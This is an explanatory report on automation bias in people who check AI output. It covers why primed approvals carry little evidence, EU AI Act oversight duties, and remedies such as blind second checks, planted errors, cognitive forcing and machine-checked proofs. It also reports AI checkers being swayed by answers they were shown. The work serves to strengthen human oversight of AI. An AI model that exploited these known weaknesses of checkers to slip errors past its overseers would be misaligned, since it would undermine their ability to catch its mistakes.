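A blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so their agreement doesn't change the odds. The same is true of someone who follows the guru 80% or even 40% of the time, if they are just as likely to follow when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

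A checker who sometimes disagrees with the model isn't necessarily providing a real check. Barnett describes a student, Chad, who copies a classmate's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Chad is right more often than not, but his answer is worthless to anyone who has seen the classmate's, because his disagreements depend only on the die. A tired checker who rejects 5% of a model's answers more or less at random is no more useful, even though the rejections might make them look careful.

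Under Goldman's argument, a checker's agreement can still count after they have seen the answer. He describes two ways for Y's agreement to count. Y might reach the same belief without going through X, as a second eyewitness does. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, think of objections X hadn't considered, and agree only after answering them. Barnett makes the same point with a version of Chad who copies the answer but catches half of the mistakes in it. If this Chad never changes a correct answer, his agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 / 0.5, or 2, slightly better than the primed listeners' 1.7.

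*When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) rejects Goldman's principle that completely dependent opinions add nothing, because followers may have good reason for choosing whom to follow. *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* (Alves and Posselt) explains this with Coady's example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat the forecast may know little about weather but be good judges of forecasters. If several sensible people rely on the same forecaster, that is some evidence that the forecaster is reliable, and therefore that the forecast is right. Alexandra (2014), in *What to Believe Now*, a review of Coady's book of the same name, finds the argument persuasive and notes that it supports trusting the majority of climate scientists even if most of them rely on a few colleagues.

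Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, argued in 2013 that the idea of dependence is less useful than it seems. According to Barnett's account, Lackey distinguishes people who think critically about a source before relying on it from people who just parrot it. The critical ones provide some support of their own. Lackey thinks the parrots' irrationality can explain why they don't, without a special principle about dependence.

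Barnett replies that the chickens are a counterexample, since nobody in that story is irrational and the extra millions still add nothing. He also has a good answer to the point about choosing a source carefully. Suppose Chad has looked into his classmate's record and decided to trust her. His trust is a reason to believe her answers, but anyone who knows about it has that reason before the exam, and would still have it if Chad fell ill and never copied anything.

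When a checker approves a model's answers because they trust the model, those approvals together count as one piece of evidence about it, however many there are. If a radiologist looks into an AI system, finds it impressive, and then approves 1,000 of its results without much thought, the hospital has learned one radiologist's opinion of the system but not which results are wrong.

### What should a primed checker believe?

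A student who has just heard "I shot the prick" might then read about the experiment and realise that they probably heard it because of the suggestion. It isn't obvious what the student should now believe. Learning about priming gives them a reason to doubt what they heard, but it doesn't show that the phrase is absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses a similar case, in which a pilot works out that she has enough fuel for another fifty miles, then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair her reasoning. The altitude gives her a reason to doubt her calculation, but it is no evidence that the plane is short of fuel.

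Some philosophers think a person in this position should keep the belief if the original evidence supports it, while others think the person should become less confident. Under one proposal, called guess calibration, the person's confidence should match how reliable they would have expected to be in these circumstances. On this view, the primed listener in the worked example should be about 83% confident, however clearly they now hear the phrase.

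The encyclopedia gives an objection to guess calibration. Anton and Ana study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under guess calibration, each should be 60% confident in their own conclusion, which gives Anton no credit for having reasoned well. Under a revised rule, both should be 60% confident in whatever the evidence supports, but Ana can't follow it because she is mistaken about what the evidence supports. A primed listener has the same difficulty, because they can't find out whether they are in Anton's position or Ana's by hearing the phrase again.

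A checker also can't use their own confidence to show that they are reliable. The encyclopedia describes a doctor who has evidence that he is unreliable but counts each of his decisions as correct because he feels sure of it, and so soon credits himself with an excellent record. A checker who replays a recording, hears the suggested words every time, and concludes that they have a good ear makes much the same mistake.

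A suggestion can also be a good reason for belief. In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) discusses beliefs that people hold partly because of something with no bearing on their truth, such as which university they attended. She argues that discovering such an influence should make people revise a belief only when it is evidence of error. A transcript from software that is usually right is evidence of what the speaker said, unlike a phrase that an experimenter assigned at random, so the checker is entitled to take it into account. But a checker who believes the transcript because of the software's record, and hears the words partly because of that belief, is mistaken to count the hearing as a second reason.

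Yarandi argues in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors* that, in borderline cases, discovering that an irrelevant factor influenced a belief may be a reason to do something about it, even if the person has no good reason to abandon the belief. A primed checker might reasonably keep the belief and ask someone else to check.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people should treat their own judgments like instrument readings, a question that *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2012) explores. Someone running a checking procedure doesn't need to settle this, because the judgments they are assessing are another person's. They can measure how often the checker approves right and wrong answers and weigh the approvals accordingly.

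### What if the model is better than the checker?

If a model is right more often than the person checking it, the person will usually do better by deferring to it. The philosopher John Hardwig, whom Alves and Posselt quote, argued that being rational sometimes means deferring to an authority. Recchia's participants ended up less accurate than the model they were questioning, so they would have benefited from deferring more.

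If the aim is to get as many right answers as possible, some priming may help, because it pushes people towards answers that are usually right. This is a serious objection to treating every influence of a suggested answer as harm. But the accuracy of the person and model together doesn't show how much the person's approval reveals about the model.

The earlier face-matching calculation, in which the system is right 95% of the time, shows how far apart these can be. The table adds someone who always copies the system's answer.

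| | Final accuracy | Agrees when the system is right | Agrees when the system is wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person judges without the label | 84% | 84% | 16% | 5.3 |
| Person sees the label first | 92% | 93% | 31% | 3.0 |
| Person copies the label | 95% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

The person who copies the system's answers is the most accurate but provides no information about the system. An employer who cares only about accuracy could use those answers directly and save the person's salary.

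The two listeners in the first invented example are equally accurate, but the reliability of their approvals differs just as sharply. When the listener who hasn't seen the machine's transcript agrees with it, the transcript is right 98.8% of the time. When the other listener reads the transcript and approves it, it is right 93.5% of the time, which is not much better than the machine's own 90%.

Deference makes sense only if someone has good reason to think the model is usually right, and people who defer can't provide that reason. Suppose the face-matching system's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%, perhaps because the cameras changed. If the agreement rates in the table stay the same, the person who judges without labels will agree with the system about 7 percentage points less often, and the one who sees the labels about 6 points less often. The person who copies will still agree with everything,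 and the share of wrong final answers will triple. A checker who is only partly swayed can still give a useful warning in this case.

Judgments people make before seeing the model's answer are much less informative when they can't do the task. On Recchia's hard questions, which had two possible answers, people were right only 55% of the time on their own. If they were equally accurate whether the model was right or wrong, they would have agreed with it 55% of the time when it was right and 45% when it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. After questioning the model, they favoured its answer about 82% of the time when it was right and at most 62% when it was wrong, a ratio of at least 1.3. Seeing the answer doesn't seem to have made their agreement weaker evidence, probably because it was such weak evidence to begin with.

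## Which procedures keep the checker's judgment separate?

Cold judgments take time to collect, so many organisations start with something cheaper and warn people that a suggested answer may mislead them.

### Warnings, training and the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires companies that provide these systems to enable the people overseeing them "to remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias.

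The duty doesn't apply yet because an amendment postponed the original deadline of 2 August 2026. The amendment took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Garrigues in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* says the high-risk rules will apply to the uses listed in the Act from 2 December 2027, and to AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2028. Technical standards should help companies comply, but only one, on quality management, had been published by October 2026.

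Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as just giving notice. They also point out that the duty falls only on the provider, who controls the design and the instructions. Automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload and accountability, which the organisation using the system influences. A breach would be hard to prove too, because a single bad decision doesn't show bias and often nobody knows what the right decision was. They want the standards to refer to current research on what reduces the bias.

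That research gives little reason to expect a notice to help much. The stronger warning about wrong subtitles had no clear effect, and the Canadian jury instructions stopped helping after a week. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2018 face-matching experiment in which researchers told some people to ignore the computer's verdict. Those people still did better when the verdict was right than when it was wrong, so they had evidently used it.

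Training seems to leave much of the problem in place. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors with 20 hours of training on AI got their first-choice diagnosis right 91% of the time when all the AI's advice was sound, but 76% of the time when half the cases came with flawed advice. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of the doctors consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat.

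A more specific warning would state how accurate the system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations as a possible remedy and describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which those with a better opinion of AI corrected fewer of its wrong suggestions. But an overall accuracy rate doesn't show which answers are wrong, and stating it didn't help when Kokje and colleagues tried it. They gave 94 people the verdicts of a system that was right about 93% of the time, and told them in different blocks that it was 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. People gained most from the system when they were told its accuracy was unknown.

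Paying people to be accurate helps more, but it only partly restores their willingness to say they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people declined to answer about 35% of the time without AI advice and only 1% of the time with it. Payment raised the rate among people with advice to 7%. They also overrode the advice more often, and their accuracy improved.

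Warnings cost almost nothing to give. If they work too well, though, people may start rejecting correct output, as Laux and Ruschemeier note.

### Judging before the answer appears

Forensic scientists have a stricter procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Itiel Dror, whose team tested the ranked fingerprint lists, set it out with colleagues in 2015. For a fingerprint, it works roughly like this:

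1. The examiner studies the print from the crime scene on its own, marks the details they can see, and records how sure they are of them.
2. Only then does the examiner look at the suspect's print.
3. The examiner compares the two. They may revise their earlier notes within limits, and they record each change.
4. Facts about the case arrive last, and only if the comparison needs them. A colleague keeps back the rest, such as a confession.

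The FBI examiners who wrongly matched a blurred print to Brandon Mayfield found new details in it after they had seen his clear print. Under this procedure, they would have recorded those details as late additions, and a reviewer could have asked why nobody saw them earlier.

There is good evidence that the facts in step 4 do harm. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes a 2006 study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Difficult prints were the most affected. This supports withholding these facts, but the study didn't test the whole procedure.

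Experts who transcribe forensic audio work in a similar way. Harrington says they begin with no information about the case and usually write several drafts before they see any. If the police already have a transcript, the expert may review it, but only after finishing an independent one. Normally at least two people work on the transcript. In some laboratories one person drafts and another checks, while in others each writes a separate version and they compare the results. Writing separate versions is safer, because a colleague's draft can also prime the person checking it.

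This takes an hour or more for each minute of unclear audio, and the whole job, including the report, takes weeks to months. Harrington thinks it very likely that experts never see the vast majority of recordings used as evidence. A less demanding proposal in the same submission is that police transcribers should have no connection to the case and should start without knowing what it is about.

Software can impose the same order on ordinary users. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but picked the wrong ingredient on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the suggestion immediately. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. The researchers call these three designs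 cognitive forcing. The table covers only the questions on which the AI was wrong.

| | Picked the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 48% |

Designs that forced people to think recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost because of the suggestion. Across all questions, people with AI did about equally well whether or not the design forced them to think (56% and 57%), and better than people without AI (42%). The three forcing designs didn't differ reliably, so writing down an answer may have helped no more than having to wait.

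In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) isolated the effect of showing AI suggestions before or after a person's initial diagnosis. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of animals. Eleven saw the AI's flags from the start, and eight made a diagnosis before they could reveal them. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

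Part of that gap comes from the flag itself. The software flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%, so its confidence was almost the same for findings just above and just below that threshold. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 20% of the findings just below the threshold and 48% of those just above it. Those who judged before seeing the flags reported 25% and 40%. The second group seldom changed an answer after seeing the flags, so most of their 15-point jump must have some other cause. Subtracting that jump from the first group's 28-point jump leaves about 13 points attributable to the flag.

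Judging first had little effect on accuracy. On the findings with the most reliable answers, radiologists who judged first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for the others. When the AI was right, the figures were 94% and 96%. These differences could easily be due to chance, but they are in the expected directions. The AI was more accurate than either group, so relying on it slightly more was reasonable. Judging first also took no longer, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image.

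Forcing designs don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing designs reduced the bias from an AI's recommendations. The designs failed especially with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had found a milder form of this difference. On the harder part of their task, where participants also had to choose the best replacement, forcing clearly helped only those who enjoy effortful thinking.

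### Do people keep their first judgment?

The veterinary radiologists changed only 70 of the 10,560 findings they had written, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The pathologists tested by Rosbach and colleagues moved about halfway to the AI's estimate, but two weeks had passed since their first answers, and they had probably forgotten many of them.

A newer trial found much more revision. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Forty-three answered before seeing the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. Fourteen of these doctors asked the AI nothing further, yet all of them changed an answer.

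The veterinary software marked a finding with a red triangle. GPT-4's output included a list of disagreements with the doctor and a critique of each diagnosis, which is much harder to ignore. Most of the changes were improvements, since the model scored nearly 90% alone and the doctors scored 75% with their usual resources.

Doctors who judged first scored 82%, and doctors who saw the AI first scored 85%. That difference could be due to chance, but those who saw the AI first did better by about nine points on the final diagnosis and next steps. Everett and colleagues didn't add errors to the AI's advice, so the trial is much better evidence of how far judging first may lower doctors' scores when the advice is good than of how well it protects them from bad advice.

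A hospital can treat the patient according to the revised diagnosis and use the first diagnosis, which the AI can't have influenced, to assess the AI. But many systems let people overwrite the first diagnosis, so it is lost.

The record should include the person's decision as well as what they observed. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists read breast images alongside wrong AI risk estimates. In 19% of the cases they categorized correctly, they still followed the AI's error when recommending what to do next. They made the opposite mistake, choosing the wrong category but the right recommendation, in only 4% of evaluations. Comparing only the categories would therefore have made the trainees seem more independent of the AI than they were.

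### Hiding the suggestion

A second checker can work without seeing the suggested answer. Article 14 comes close to requiring this for systems that identify people remotely, such as from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But the rule lets both people know the system's answer, so one wrong match could mislead both. EU or national law can also waive the rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it would be disproportionate, and a wrong match may do the most damage in those fields.

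A blind check finds more errors but creates disputes. In the first invented example, the listener who hadn't read the transcript disagreed with the machine on 180 of the 1,000 clips. The machine was wrong on 90 of them and the listener on the other 90. Someone has to settle these disputes, and a supervisor who reads both versions before playing the clip is in the same position as the students who got two suggestions for the Bain call. It would be better to have a third person transcribe the disputed clips without seeing either version.

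If a full second pass costs too much, an organisation can check a random sample. With the same figures, people transcribing 200 items without seeing the machine's answers would produce about 36 disputes and find about 18 machine errors. The organisation could then count how many of those errors its regular checkers had approved.

In database searches, examiners need to see the candidates but don't need to see how the computer ranked them. Some fingerprint examiners want to remove the scores and shuffle the list, which is a sensible response to the finding that examiners favour candidates near the top. Scores affect inexperienced people as well. In the 2025 facial recognition study, 149 volunteers compared a photograph of a criminal with three candidates, each shown with a randomly assigned confidence score. On a seven-point scale, volunteers rated a face's similarity at 4.2 on average when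 its score was 98 and 3.2 when its score was 84.

Removing the scores would prevent this, but it would not stop people from choosing a match when none of the candidates is the criminal. The candidates were look-alikes whom the researchers presumed innocent, yet 110 of the 149 volunteers picked one of them as the criminal. Just presenting three faces as possible matches may have suggested that one of them was right.

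Shuffling also slows examiners down, because they can no longer start with the most likely candidates. They could regain some of the ranking's benefit by looking at the ranks after recording a verdict on each candidate.

### Showing more than one answer

For written questions, showing the checker arguments for each possible answer, or the evidence without a verdict, can help. People who read arguments for both sides gave less weight to the model's answer. Google's fact-checking raters did better with quoted evidence alone than with the system's conclusion.

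The forensic experiments give reason not to apply this to recordings. About half the students accepted a bad phrase even after accepting a better one, so listeners given two rival transcripts are still open to suggestion.

*AI Watchdog* reports that across five studies with 731 people, explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. In another study, showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, and showing all of it reduced that reliance further. So when people can follow the working, they should probably see all of it.

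By contrast, nobody can check how the software reached a similarity score for two faces. When Kokje and colleagues added such scores to the AI's verdicts, people became more certain and slightly more accurate overall, but no better at rejecting the wrong verdicts.

### Planting errors to measure the checker

An organisation can also plant errors to find out how many its checkers miss. In airport security, software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of luggage and records whether the screener notices them.

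Suppose a checker catches 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. With a sample that small, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 370 planted errors. If the checker also corrected 45 genuine errors in the batch, and those were as easy to catch as the planted ones, the batch began with about 45 / 0.6 = 75 genuine errors and still contains about 30.

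The test also needs items known to be correct, or a checker who rejects everything will get a perfect score. Dividing the approval rate for correct items by the approval rate for planted errors gives a likelihood ratio, which can replace guesswork about how strongly an approval suggests that an answer is correct. A checker who approves 95% of the correct items and 40% of the planted errors has a ratio of about 2.4. If some people check the same items without a suggested answer, the organisation can also measure how much the suggestion contributes to missed errors.

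The result depends on which errors are planted. A checker who catches every absurd error, such as an officer turning into a frog, may still pass a plausible one, such as "Yeah I know". The best errors to plant are probably the machine's own past mistakes on recordings whose words are known. Some should be omissions, because checkers also miss what a machine leaves out. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these errors of omission from errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice.

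Planted errors take up checkers' time. They can also do harm, because a wrong phrase can persist after a correction, so they belong in separate recordings that no court will use. Planting many also makes errors more common than usual, and checkers who keep finding them may look harder than they normally would. The measured detection rate might then be too high.

### Letting a machine check the proof

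For some mathematical claims, a program can check the reasoning so that no person has to judge it. Proof assistants such as Lean check proofs written in a formal language. A small core of the program tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so a persuasive explanation or the author's reputation can't affect the result.

*The Mathocalypse* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes OpenAI's release in October 2026 of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a version for Lean. The conjecture concerns puzzles with many unknowns and rules. Each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one leaves a single permitted value for the other. The conjecture is that for any small positive number ε, if each unknown has enough possible values, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some solution satisfies at least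 a fraction 1 − ε of the rules from puzzles in which no solution satisfies more than a fraction ε. NP-hard means, roughly, that an efficient method for this problem would give efficient methods for a vast range of other problems that seem to have none.

Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement is the Unique Games Conjecture. A statement about some ε rather than every ε would be much weaker, yet a proof of it could pass the same check. A formula may also look familiar but mean something slightly different because of how Lean defines its terms. In Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, which can't be negative, and the standard library defines 1/0 as 0.

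Reading the statement and its definitions takes far less work than reading the proof, but priming can return here, because someone who knows what a formal statement is supposed to mean may read that meaning into it. A mathematician could guard against this by writing out what the statement means before learning which theorem it is supposed to express.

The same method works for software if someone can specify exactly what the program should do, though the checker then has to judge the specification. It doesn't work for tasks like transcribing a whisper in a noisy room, because no formal statement can establish what the person said.

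### AI checkers are swayed too

Giving the check to another AI doesn't remove the problem. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, GPT-4 was supposed to analyse each case independently even when the doctor had answered first. In 58 cases the researchers examined afterwards, the model's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen the doctor's answer and 3% of the time when it hadn't. Telling the model to disregard the doctor's answer did not reliably prevent this overlap. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but the gap is very large.

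Other experiments with planted details have found similar results. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) describes one in which researchers added a single invented detail to medical cases and collected 5,400 responses from six models. Depending on the model, 50% to 83% of the responses repeated the detail or elaborated on it. A cautionary prompt reduced the rate but did not bring it to zero. In another experiment, wrong suggestions from simulated students made models less accurate, especially smaller ones.

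Lavinda also tested the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026 with five chemistry reports, each altered to contain an error. When asked to evaluate the results, it caught three of the errors. It missed the other two until Lavinda said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, without saying what. In one case it recognised that a unit was wrong but kept a conclusion that depended on that unit. When it evaluated an unaltered report, it calculated the yield correctly but raised speculative doubts. Six conversations are too few to estimate how often any of this happens.

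An AI checker has one practical advantage over a person. An organisation can open a new session for very little money, supply only the evidence, and get a judgment made without seeing the suggested answer. This should work better than showing the model an answer and telling it to ignore that answer. *Trusting the Tool* applies a related method to models that audit computer code, requiring a model to commit to a judgment before it sees a scanning tool's report. But a new session of the model that suggested the answer will tend to repeat that model's mistakes, so its judgment can add little even when it hasn't seen the answer.

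When a person and a model both work on a case, each should answer before seeing the other's answer. If the doctor answers first and then pastes the diagnosis into the model, as in the trial, the doctor's judgment stays separate, but the diagnosis may influence the model's answer.

### Matching the remedy to the task

| Remedy | Tasks it suits | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings and training | Any, as a supplement | Weak; trained doctors still followed wrong advice | Low, though people may reject more correct answers |
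| Recording a cold judgment | Scans, labels and cases that people can judge alone | Reduced reliance on wrong advice in some experiments and failed in others; the first record stays free of the suggestion | No extra time on animal X-rays; some benefit of good advice may be lost |
| Sequential unmasking | Fingerprints and forensic audio | Strong that case facts sway examiners; indirect for the full procedure | High; unclear audio takes 60 to 100 times its length |
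| Blind second check | High-stakes cases, or a random sample of routine ones | Mostly indirect, from how primed checkers' errors overlap | A second full judgment, plus disputes to settle |
| Removing ranks and scores | Fingerprint and face searches | Good that ranks and scores sway people; the candidate list may still mislead them | Slower searches |
| Arguments for each answer, or evidence without a verdict | Written claims that people can look up | Moderate; rival transcripts don't protect listeners | More to read |
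| Planted errors | Large volumes of similar items | Measures misses directly, if the plants resemble real errors | Checkers' time and careful preparation |
| Machine-checked proof | Mathematics and precisely specified software | Very strong for the formal statement | Someone must write the formal version and confirm what it means |
| New AI session without the answer | Tasks a model can do from the evidence | Good that models shown an answer are swayed; little on how much a new session helps | Low, but models share many mistakes |
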